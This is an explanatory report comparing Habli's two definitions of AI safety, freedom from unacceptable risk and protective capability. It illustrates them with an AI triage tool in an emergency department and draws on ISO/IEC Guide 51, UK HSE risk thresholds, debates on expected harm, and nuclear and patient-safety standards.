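# Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and safety as the capability to protect: two definitions and what follows for AI

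## Two definitions of safety and the terms they rest on

AI safety is the effort to keep the use of artificial intelligence from causing harm. Its concerns range from crashes of driverless cars to the long-term dangers of very capable systems. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) finds no clear consensus, in research or in practice, on what makes an AI system safe. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, has proposed a definition in two versions. The first is "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The second differs only in replacing "Freedom" with "Protection".

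The two sentences nonetheless describe different things. The first, which this report calls the freedom definition, describes a condition in which the danger is absent or small enough, however that came about. The second, the protection definition, requires protection that exists and works.

Both definitions come from a short discussion paper, *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, which Habli first deposited in a university repository in October 2023. In the March 2024 version, Habli (2024) called the protection wording "more constructive and affirmative". In the final version, published at a European conference on dependable computing, Habli (2025) dropped the word "constructive" and added that the paper focuses on freedom from unacceptable risk. Habli traces that definition to William Lowrance's 1976 book on acceptable risk. Fearnley and Habli call it a dominant definition in safety science, especially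 in industry, though by no means the only one.

Habli calls the two definitions "interwoven" and treats protection as the means and freedom from unacceptable risk as the intended result. Protection is often maintained through constant technical and social adjustment. Because the result is only intended, protection can exist without achieving it.

### The basic terms, on one example

Both definitions depend on the same few terms, which an emergency department can illustrate. Patients arrive faster than doctors can see them, so a nurse sorts them by urgency, a step called triage. *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*, from the US government health research agency AHRQ, explains that a patient's triage category determines when they will be seen, in what kind of room, and whether by a physician.

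Some hospitals now give triage nurses an AI tool that recommends how urgently each patient needs care. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the tool's vendor, describe one used in three American emergency departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and how they arrived to estimate the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and may overrule the recommendation.

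The standard vocabulary for what could go wrong here comes from *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), usually known as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote it for people who draft safety standards for all kinds of products and systems, and they confirmed the text in July 2025. The table paraphrases its terms and applies them to the hospital.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | In the emergency department |
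|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment | A patient with a blood infection dies because treatment came late |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The tool can rank a very ill patient too low |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often wrong rankings hurt patients, and how badly |
| Acceptable (or tolerable) risk | The level of risk that people accept in a given context, on society's current values | The rate of such injuries that patients, staff and regulators would put up with |
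| Protective measure | Any action or means that removes a hazard or reduces a risk | The nurse's own check; a second look at everyone still waiting after half an hour |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once protective measures are in place | The injuries that still happen after the nurse's check and the second look |

There is experimental evidence for the hazard in the second row. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center gave several language models pairs of real emergency records from patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. As Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, the models picked out that patient well above chance when the records held only neutral clinical facts. Adding a note that a patient was a heavy user of the emergency department turned the model's choice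 the wrong way in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The models were choosing between two patients in an experiment, so the percentages don't measure how often a working triage tool fails, but they do show a hazard that few people would have listed beforehand.

Harm is the most disputed word in the table. Guide 51 limits it to harm to health, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) describe growing pressure to broaden the definition for AI, particularly to include the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. If the tool made psychiatric patients wait longer, year after year, but none of them suffered a physical injury, it would be hard to call that a safety failure under Guide 51. Habli leaves open whether such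 wrongs belong to safety or to ethics more broadly, but asks safety engineers to consider them either way.

The term "protective measure" covers guards and alarms, but also training, supervision and changes to the design itself. In the ISO/IEC ranking, inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard, comes first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. The reason given is that measures built into the product tend to keep working, whereas guards fail, people bypass them, and users may not follow the instructions. If a "frequent visitor" label skews the tool's output, the hospital would do better to keep the label out of the tool's input than to remind nurses to watch for its effects.

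Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", which means the same as Habli's first sentence. One page later, in a clause correcting the popular idea that safe things carry no risk, it describes "safe" as being "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This second wording shifts from freedom to protection, and it covers only hazards that have been recognized. Before Jarrett's experiment, hardly anyone had recognized that the frequent-visitor label put patients at risk. That risk already counted against safety under the formal definition, but not under the later clause.

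### What each definition asks of the hospital

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Made-up numbers show how these fit together. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive in a month and 200 of them are critically ill. The tool ranks 5% of those 200 too low, which makes ten dangerous rankings, and the nurse catches eight of the ten. The number that gets through is

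200 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.

Someone using the freedom definition looks at the 2 and asks whether two badly delayed patients in 10,000 are acceptable, given how ill they are and how long they wait. Someone using the protection definition looks at the 0.8, the share of wrong rankings the nurse catches, and asks what catches them and whether it would still do so at four in the morning with forty people in the waiting room. If the nurse's share fell to 0.5, five patients in 10,000 would be badly delayed instead of two, even if the AI stayed the same.

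The 0.8, which is the share of the tool's mistakes that the nurse catches, is also easy to overestimate. A nurse who has learned to trust the tool may catch fewer of its mistakes than the same nurse would have avoided alone. Nurses at a Jordanian hospital raised concerns about this effect, known as automation bias, in a pilot study covered by *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice*.

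Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and then modelled what AI-assisted triage might do per 10,000 visits. Their scenarios gave 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is about one to ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided, depending on which ends of the two ranges go together. These are projections under assumed thresholds, not results observed in hospitals, but they show why the 2 in the example cannot be judged on its own. A false alarm sends staff to a patient who could have waited, so another patient waits longer. Moving the tool's threshold therefore shifts risk from one group of patients to another, which is why Habli treats acceptability as a social question that depends on who is judging the risk and what else they have to consider.

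A hospital might try to settle the matter by comparing the tool with ordinary practice. That would be a low standard, since published rates of mis-triage run from 14.5% to 33% even with well-tested triage scales, according to the study protocol *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*. But Habli warns against taking clinicians' past performance, out of its context, as the main benchmark, because it may not suit new or unforeseen situations. A tool can make fewer mistakes than nurses but make them on patients whom no nurse would have missed.

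### Why the tool is not safe or unsafe by itself

The AI model alone could not determine the 2 in the example, because it depended on who came in and what the nurse did. Habli therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system in its context, and lists five kinds of context: other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved, and the social and political setting.

All five are present in the emergency department. The records software supplies the patient's history, including labels. The hardware includes the pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor for blood oxygen. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* points out that it overestimates oxygen levels in patients with darker skin and can hide a dangerous shortage. A tool that receives a falsely healthy reading can process it correctly and still rank the patient too low in the queue. The layout of the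 waiting room affects whether anyone notices a patient getting worse. The nurse may not have time to question the tool's output. Habli's example of the social setting is a service that relies on technology to make up for missing staff, which in a hospital would leave fewer people to check the tool.

So a model can be acceptably safe in one hospital and not in the next. Research from Lebanon, also covered in the *Integrative Review*, found that AI triage systems needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness before they were acceptably accurate. Standards writers have also begun to treat protection as a joint effort. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplement Guide 51 for cases where people, machines and their surroundings reduce risk together, but they do not cover medical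 devices.

This dependence on context is not unique to AI, since the safety of a crane also depends on its driver and the ground beneath it. In Habli's account, AI adds a second context, inside the model. The model's outputs carry the biases and associations of its training data. Jarrett's team similarly suggest, to explain their own result, that the models may have picked up the stigma in clinical language, which leads human staff to take some patients less seriously.

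### Under-specification and opacity

Habli identifies two features of AI that strain established safety practice. The first is under-specificity, the gap between what people want from a system and the concrete specification engineers build to. The hospital wants the patients who most need a doctor to go first, while the tool that Levin and colleagues describe predicts critical care, surgery and admission. These outcomes are sensible but imperfect stand-ins for need. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home the same evening, and none of the three outcomes would reflect the urgency. An engineer can test the tool thoroughly against its specification without finding this problem, because the specification itself differs from what the hospital wants.

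Habli thinks the usual hazard-by-hazard analysis is feasible, though hard, for a single-purpose tool. It is much harder for general-purpose models, because their developers often avoid stating a definite purpose, which leaves no fixed list of uses from which to derive hazards. A hospital that chooses such a model for triage has a purpose, but it usually lacks the developer's access to the model and its training data, which it would need to estimate how likely harm is.

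The second feature is opacity, which means that people cannot see how the model gets from input to output. This makes it hard to predict which patients a tool will misjudge, or to trace the cause afterwards. Levin and colleagues' tool gives the nurse an explanation, generated by a method that assigns each input a share of the result. A nurse who reads that a normal oxygen level lowered the ranking can check the sensor. But the explanation shows only what moved the score, not whether the score is reliable for this patient. It protects a patient only when the nurse has the time and authority to act on it.

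Opacity makes both definitions harder to apply. The 5% in the arithmetic is an average over past patients. Without some understanding of how the tool fails, we can't be confident that it will hold for the next ones, so the 2 is uncertain. The 0.8 is no more certain, because it is hard to design a check for mistakes that nobody can describe.

### Questions the definitions raise

The two definitions mostly go together, as Habli's ordering of means and result suggests. But a second hospital could reach the same figure of 2, and so the same residual risk, with a tool that ranks only 1% of critically ill patients too low and nobody checking it. Whether that hospital is equally safe depends on whether an accurate tool counts as protection or only reduces the need for it, and people who agree on every number could still disagree about that.

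The two definitions may also lead a builder to do different work. A builder can meet a limit on harm by any means, but a requirement to protect calls for particular protective measures that must be present and work. The definitions also call for different evidence, such as a count of injured patients for the first and, for the second, a test of how many deliberate errors the nurse sends back. They are still connected, because by Habli's own account, confidence in freedom from unacceptable risk depends partly on how effective the protective measures are.

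The measurement can also go out of date. The hospital measures its figure of 2 in March. By September, the vendor has updated the model, two experienced nurses have left, and a new respiratory virus has changed the mix of patients. Someone has to check whether the figure still holds and fix the protection if it doesn't.

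## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

A hospital can estimate that two in 10,000 patients will be badly delayed, but someone must still decide whether that is few enough for the hospital to count as safe. William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), to which Habli traces the freedom definition, came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences and separates measuring risk from deciding whether to accept it. Davis (1976) made Lowrance's point to physicists in an editorial titled *Public safety*, writing that they can measure or estimate risk but cannot evaluate safety. Once they have made the risks known, the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept them.

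That decision requires more than one number. Davis pointed out that policymakers in 1976 could not properly judge the relative safety of nuclear power because nobody had complete comparisons of the risks and benefits of nuclear, coal and the other competing energy sources.

### The wording in the standards

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of Guide 51, makes the same distinction between measuring and judging in its introduction. It describes evaluating risk as "an empirical scientific activity" and judging safety as assessing whether a risk is acceptable, which depends partly on a society's economic and educational background. The definition of safety has changed little since then.

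| Edition | Safety | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" | Physical injury, or damage to health or property |
| 1999 | "freedom from unacceptable risk" | The same, plus damage to the environment |
| 2014 | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | The same as in 1999, without the word "physical" |

The 1990 wording, which ISO/IEC took from a 1986 general guide to standards terms, is Habli's definition without the final words "caused by the use of AI". In 1999, ISO/IEC dropped "of harm", which was redundant because their definition of risk already mentioned harm. The 2014 change from "unacceptable" to "not tolerable" did not alter the meaning, since ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Removing "physical" from the definition of harm mattered more, because it allowed the definition to cover injury to mental health.

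The bigger change is in who judges whether a risk is tolerable. Since 1999 the guide has included a procedure for this, called risk evaluation. Under the 2014 text, either the committee that drafts a standard or the manufacturer that uses it may carry out the assessment. The guide still bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society", but in practice a committee or a company says what those values are. Lowrance had wanted the public or its representatives to decide.

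### Risk as expected harm

The ISO/IEC definition of risk leaves open how to combine probability and severity. Habli gives the usual technical answer, which is to multiply. Where several outcomes are possible, the products add up:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here each p is the probability of one outcome, each s is its severity, and the sum is the expected harm. Risk analysts widely adopted this measure after an influential 1975 American report. A good argument for using it is that, over many independent repetitions, the average harm settles close to the expected harm, so someone who always picks the option with the lowest expected harm will do the least damage in the long run.

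The formula needs a common scale of severity, but there is no obvious way to decide, for example, how many broken legs equal a death. Analysts often count only deaths and assume that lesser injuries rise and fall with them. In the emergency department, counting only deaths would leave out a patient who survives a stroke but loses the ability to speak because treatment came late.

A choice may also not be repeated often enough for its outcomes to average out. The philosopher Niklas Möller imagines a society choosing between two medicines for a disease that has become rare. Medicine A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and medicine B has a 50% chance of killing 30. Otherwise, neither kills anyone.

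A: 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

B: 0.5 × 30 = 15 expected deaths

A carries less risk by the formula. But the society makes this choice only once, and B can never kill more than 30 people, so it is quite reasonable to call B safer.

A defender of expected harm could answer that the sum undercounts A's worst case, because losing a million people at once does more damage than a million separate deaths. If that outcome counted as more than 1.5 million deaths, B would have the lower expected harm. But this adds a judgement about what people find unacceptable to what was supposed to be only a measurement. The problem is most serious for the largest harms people fear from AI, which would happen at most once.

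### Absolute safety, relative safety and risks worth taking

The freedom definition is relative, because it allows any acceptable risk. Absolute safety would mean no risk at all, and some writers on aviation have used "safety" in this sense, defining it as the absence of accidents. ISO/IEC wrote in 1999 that "There can be no absolute safety", repeating a sentence from 1990, and the US Supreme Court has held that "safe" does not mean free of risk. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid "safety" as a descriptive word, preferring "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" for a guarantee.

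Relative safety has its own problem, which is that it can count very dangerous choices as safe. A dying patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills three patients in ten, but nobody would call that operation safe. Yet the freedom definition makes it safe if an "acceptable" risk is simply one worth taking for the benefits. To avoid that result, the definition has to set a limit on acceptable risk that doesn't rise with the benefits. Similarly, if a developer defends releasing a risky AI model because it will speed up medical research, the release may be worth it and the model may still be unsafe.

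Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has terms for this difference. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. People regard a "broadly acceptable" risk as trivial in daily life. They put up with a "tolerable" risk for some benefit, provided that it is properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. HSE rules out an "unacceptable" risk whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Guide 51 has no separate term for the middle band.

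### How regulators set the limits

HSE attached numbers to the boundaries between the bands. Each is one person's risk of death in a year.

| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 1 in 10,000 figure applies to people on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society. HSE describes all the figures as guidelines to be read with common sense. They grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield's report on the inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Layfield wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE later recalled that using the word "tolerable" for industrial risk was new at the time.

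The upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, far below the limit for workers. Most of the argument is about risks in the middle band, which British law requires companies to reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE treats *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine, as the leading case. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

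A company must adopt a sensible safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, valued the avoidance of one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It multiplied the benefit by a factor of at least 1, rising to perhaps 10 near the upper limit of tolerable risk. If a new valve would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the life of a plant, the benefit is worth about £165,000. A plant near the bottom of the tolerable band would have to fit the valve if it cost up to about that much, and a plant near the top might have to spend up to £1.65 million.

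Whether a risk in the middle band is acceptable therefore depends on both its level and the cost of lowering it. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable at a plant where no affordable measure would lower it, but unacceptable at a plant where a cheap valve would.

### Acceptable to whom, and given what else

Habli wants decision-makers to ask to whom a risk is acceptable and given what other considerations. The hospital example shows why the first question matters. Suppose one in ten of the badly delayed patients dies because of the delay. That makes 0.2 deaths per 10,000 patients, or a risk of 1 in 50,000 for the average patient, which would fall within HSE's tolerable band for someone who visits once a year. But all of those deaths occur among the 200 critically ill patients, whose risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. HSE did not design its limits for clinical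 care, but in any setting a group can face a much higher risk than the average suggests.

HSE met the same problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year across the whole population, a risk that HSE would normally call broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped the safety checks on their heating systems, which put their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average. Habli goes further and asks that affected people, or representatives they trust, take part in the decision and consider whether the system's benefits and risks are shared fairly.

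The second question, "given what else", covers the alternatives and their costs. HSE generally advised against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering a site where people already live. Public feeling counts too. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies offering adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low.

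Regulators also consider whether deaths come singly or together, as in the choice between the two medicines. For a major industrial site, HSE proposed to treat an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 a year. If a thousand neighbours each faced the maximum individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, an average of 0.1 would die each year, so under these two limits HSE would tolerate ten times as many deaths if they came one at a time. The later circular instead told inspectors to use the expected number of deaths, citing research that questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

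Khlaaf and West (2025) reported in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that, as of April 2025, legislatures and international bodies had yet to agree on comparable limits for the risk society would tolerate from AI, and that AI companies were setting their own limits in the meantime. Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to companies setting these limits on much the same grounds as Lowrance. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk.

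One explanation for the lack of a number is that AI has too many uses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, argues that nobody can assure an AI system's safety without considering an intended use, because the harms people accept in education differ greatly from those they accept in health care. That is a good reason not to set one tolerance for each model, but it does not rule out numbers altogether. HSE's limits cover both farms and nuclear reactors because they apply to the person exposed, not the technology. A government could set a similar limit on anyone's yearly risk of death from AI systems, though it would be harder to estimate whether a general-purpose model met it.

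### A low estimate may be a poor one

In 2006 Möller and two fellow philosophers, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, argued that a low estimated risk is not enough for safety. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People ask whether something is safe in order to decide whether to rely on it.
2. When they decide, they have only an estimate of the risk, and some estimates rest on much better knowledge than others.
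3. If two options have the same estimated probability and severity of harm, the one with the better-founded estimate is safer.
4. Safety therefore depends on how uncertain the estimate is, as well as on probability and severity.

The first premise only limits the argument to the concept of safety that matters for decisions, which is also the subject of Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006). The second premise is hard to deny for anything that involves both people and machines. Möller holds in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that every evaluation of risk in such settings is an estimate and so carries some epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from gaps in knowledge.

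The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Möller supports with a story about a bridge. A walker in the jungle comes to an old wooden bridge that looks unsafe. People in the local village have said that the chance of such a bridge breaking is less than 1 in 10,000. On another walk, a team of scientists accompanying her examines a bridge carefully and puts the chance at 1 in 5,000. The second figure is at least twice as high, yet she may reasonably feel safer on the second bridge, because she has far better grounds for believing the figure.

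Someone who thinks that safety is simply low risk can reply that the walker should not take the villagers' number at face value. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that they are right and a 10% chance that the bridge is rotten, in which case it has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking. Her own estimate is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900. That is worse than the scientists' 1 in 5,000, so the inspected bridge is safer because it is less risky, and the puzzle disappears. But the 10% is close to a guess. If she had put it at 1%, her estimate would have been about 1 in 5,000, level with the scientists' figure. The comparison hangs on a number for which she has almost no evidence, and a single probability hides that. Some decision theorists therefore prefer to give a range of probabilities when the evidence is thin.

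Engineering practice also supports Möller and Hansson's view. Engineers would rather build with a fireproof material than use a flammable one and keep it cool, even if they calculate that the cooling will hardly ever fail, because the fireproof material also protects against errors in the calculation. Möller concludes in his thesis that such principles make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson discusses the same question in *Safe Design*, using the *Titanic*, which had watertight compartments but too few lifeboats, as a warning.

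Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied that safety is still the opposite of risk if risk is defined broadly enough. If risk includes uncertainty about what will happen and how bad it will be, and probability is only one way of describing that uncertainty, then the bridge nobody has inspected is riskier. Aven thus accepts that poor knowledge makes something less safe, but he treats it as part of risk.

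The disagreement is partly about words, but the choice of words affects the freedom definition. Under Aven's concept of risk, a danger can be unacceptable because nobody understands it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by probability and severity alone, so a manufacturer who followed it literally could call a product safe because of a low risk estimate that it had little reason to believe. This matters especially for AI tools, which often have short records of use. Habli keeps the standard concept of risk but argues that people should state freedom from unacceptable risk with a degree of confidence, which falls as the gaps in their knowledge grow. AI models that diagnose rare diseases badly, for instance, often do so because people know little about those diseases.

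Any of these solutions makes it harder to separate measuring from judging, as Lowrance does, because deciding how much evidence is enough to trust an estimate is already a judgement. Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable and proposes one that rests on shared judgement. In the thesis, Möller also rejects the common complaint that the public is irrational to refuse a risk that experts call small, because people who doubt the estimate may have good reason to refuse.

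### Which harms count

The freedom definition also depends on what counts as harm, which is disputed for AI. Fearnley and Habli describe the concept of safety expanding to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and threats to humanity's survival, and milder harms, such as a decline in emotional wellbeing. When governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit included human rights and the UN's development goals under safety, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas objected that the term now covered "Pretty much all values under the sun".

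Some definitions are broad. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes unintended harm to institutions as well as to individuals and the environment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad view, on which the field aims to prevent any harm from AI, with a narrower one concerned only with catastrophes. They find the narrower view among researchers who use "AI safety" to mean the safety of future systems with very general abilities.

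*AI Safety* (2024) gives a political argument for defining safety broadly. If the definition leaves out structural harm, companies could sell racist predictive policing or discriminatory insurance pricing as "safe AI", and the label would help them keep doing so.

Fearnley and colleagues take a middle position. They would add psychological harm to the traditional list, partly because experience with social media has already led to rules that protect users from such harm. They would leave out systemic harm, which they think raises intractable practical problems for existing safety methods.

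Fearnley and Habli have a strong case on method. Expected harm requires a probability and a severity, and both are hard to estimate for a loss of trust in elections. Many systemic wrongs also aren't really risks. If a triage tool makes psychiatric patients wait longer every day, the harm is certain, and the question is whether it is just. But a hospital that called the tool safe without saying which harms it had considered would mislead its patients. A better claim would name the harms, for example "acceptably safe with respect to physical and psychological injury". Fearnley and Habli expect the wider debate to encourage this precision in safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify a claim of safety.

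Habli's scheme also classifies harm by intent, with unintended harm counted as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. Surgery fits neither category, because a surgeon cuts on purpose and with good reason. When an AI system causes harm, the people who have to prevent a recurrence need to know whether an attacker or a design flaw was responsible, though the person harmed may not care.

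### Judging by results

The greatest strength of the freedom definition is that it defines safety by what happens to people and leaves the means open. The hospital can reach an acceptable rate of dangerous delays with a careful nurse, a better tool or a method nobody has thought of yet, or it can stop using the tool. Similarly, in 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, because no control measure seemed likely to work in practice. A rule requiring a particular guard would have been useless there, and such rules also tend to tie builders to current technology.

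Even so, HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, whatever their own risk estimates show. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, HSE requires the guard even on a machine that runs for ten minutes a year, where it may make almost no difference to anyone's yearly risk.

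## Safety as the capability to protect

The guard that HSE requires on a rarely used machine is a working means of protection, though it hardly changes anyone's risk. Under the protection definition, safety consists of such means. Habli says that this definition emphasises "the existence of protective capabilities", but does not explain what a protective capability is. The nearest thing to a definition comes from engineers who study industrial accidents and write about "safety barriers".

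Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed how several industries used the term "safety barrier", found no common definition and proposed one. A safety barrier is any means, physical or not, "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" an accident or another unwanted event. The word "planned" excludes luck. If a doctor happens to walk through the waiting room and spots a patient whom the triage tool ranked too low, the patient is saved, but the doctor's walk was not a barrier because nobody planned it for that purpose. Sklet also separates a barrier's function, such as stopping a flow of gas, from the system that performs it, such as a sensor, a valve and an operator. A protective capability is the standing ability of a system, including its people and institutions, to perform barrier functions.

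### Stating a protective capability exactly

The claim "the nurse checks the tool" is too vague to test. An exact claim has five parts, which the table lists for a car's airbag and for the nurse's check.

| Part of the claim | Airbag | Nurse's check |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it protects | The driver | Critically ill patients |
| From which harm | Head and chest injuries | Death or injury because treatment came late |
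| By what means | Crash sensors, an inflator and a bag | A nurse who sees the patient and may overrule the ranking |
| Under which conditions | Frontal collisions above a certain speed | Any hour of the day, with up to forty people waiting |
| How reliably | The share of such collisions in which the bag inflates in time | The share of dangerous rankings that the nurse corrects in time |

Engineers usually express the last part as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective measure does not work when it is needed. *Level of confidence of a safety barrier*, from the European Union's railway agency, defines this probability in terms of how well and how fast the measure has to work "under all the stated conditions" and over a set period. Response time matters in triage because a correct ranking that comes an hour late may not help the patient.

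The words "all the stated conditions" matter too, because an average can hide a bad night shift. The nurse in the earlier example caught 80% of the tool's dangerous mistakes. Suppose that three quarters of those mistakes happen by day, when the nurse catches 90%, and one quarter at night, when the nurse catches 50%:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

Two patients a month are still badly delayed, but the hospital can't truthfully claim that the nurse catches 80% of mistakes at any hour. It can claim 90% by day, or at least 50% at all hours. More than half of the badly delayed patients (1.25 of the 2) now come from the night shift.

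Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority, or PSA), expects oil companies to know which conditions would stop a protective measure from working at all. PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) gives the example of bad weather, which prevents the crew from launching a rescue boat for people who fall overboard. PSA also wants barriers to be robust, meaning that they still work in circumstances somewhat different from those the designers planned for. Havtil describes a barrier's performance in terms of verifiable requirements, including capacity, reliability and the ability to withstand loads.

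### Unused and lost protection

An airbag protects a driver on every journey, even those without a crash, because it would inflate if the car hit something. Similarly, a nurse who would catch a dangerous ranking provides protection even in a week when the tool makes none.

Protection can also disappear without anyone getting hurt. Take a small clinic with 200 emergency patients a month and the same rates as the hospital. About four of them are critically ill, and the tool ranks one of these patients too low roughly every five months. If the nurse stops checking, the chance that three months pass without a single dangerous ranking is

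e^(−0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.55.

So the clinic's record for the whole quarter will more likely than not look exactly as it did when the nurse was checking. Even if the tool does rank a patient too low, the patient may recover anyway, which would hide the loss for longer. PSA warns that barriers may not work when needed if companies fail to follow up on their condition. It lists major accidents in which barriers failed, were inadequate or were missing, including the Piper Alpha fire in 1988 and the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

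### How official bodies word it

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, already defines safety largely by protection. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) describes nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting the harm they cause, "resulting in protection" of people and the environment from "undue radiation risks". "Undue" has the same role here as "unacceptable" in Habli's definitions, but "protection" has a slightly different meaning. Habli uses it for the means of achieving freedom from unacceptable risk, while the IAEA uses it for the result. Both put the means before the safe condition, and the IAEA combines the two in a single definition.

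The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear plants describe the means of achieving safety as capabilities. A plant must be able to shut down the reactor and keep it shut down, remove the heat the fuel still produces, and keep any release of radioactive material within limits. Inspectors can examine each of these capabilities at a plant that has never had an accident.

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has an entry for *nuclear safety* (2014) that is almost identical to the IAEA definition. But it has "prevention of accidents or mitigation" where the IAEA has "and", and "radiation hazards" where the IAEA has "undue radiation risks". Read literally, the "or" would let a plant with a good evacuation plan and poor accident prevention count as safe. Without "undue", the entry also makes no allowance for a risk small enough to accept.

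The World Health Organization's *Patient safety* (2023) defines patient safety in two ways. The first is "the absence of preventable harm to a patient", together with a reduction in the risk of unnecessary harm to an acceptable minimum. The second, for the wider health system, is "a framework of organized activities" that creates cultures, procedures, technologies and environments which "consistently and sustainably lower risks".

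Hardly any large health system could meet the first of these, because WHO estimates that health care harms about 1 in every 10 patients and that more than half of that harm is preventable. A health system can meet the second while some patients still come to harm. The second is vaguer than IAEA's list, because an inspector can check whether a plant can remove heat more easily than whether a hospital has created a culture. But WHO counts only activities that do lower risk, so a hospital whose safety committees change nothing would not meet the second definition either.

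ISO/IEC also use both ideas. They refer to freedom in the formal definition of safety and to protection when explaining the word "safe". None of the three bodies, therefore, treats the two ideas as competing.

### The stages at which protection acts

Most accidents develop in steps, and protection can act at any of them. Sklet gives the example of an oil platform where a pipe corrodes and leaks gas, the gas catches fire, and people die. Inspectors may find the corrosion before the pipe leaks. If it leaks, the crew can shut down the process so that less gas escapes, and disconnect anything that could ignite the gas. A sprinkler system fights the fire if one starts, and escape routes let people leave. Some safety researchers use "protection" only for measures that work after the accident has begun and call earlier ones "prevention", but in Habli's definition "protection" covers the whole sequence.

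Habli illustrates the same idea for AI with a diagram. A machine learning failure starts a chain of events leading to harm, and technical, human and social lines of defence counter that chain. The table shows how those lines of defence apply to the triage tool at five stages.

| Stage | Technical | Human | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the wrong ranking | The hospital keeps the "frequent visitor" label out of the tool's input | The nurse measures vital signs carefully | Managers don't cut triage staff because the tool has arrived |
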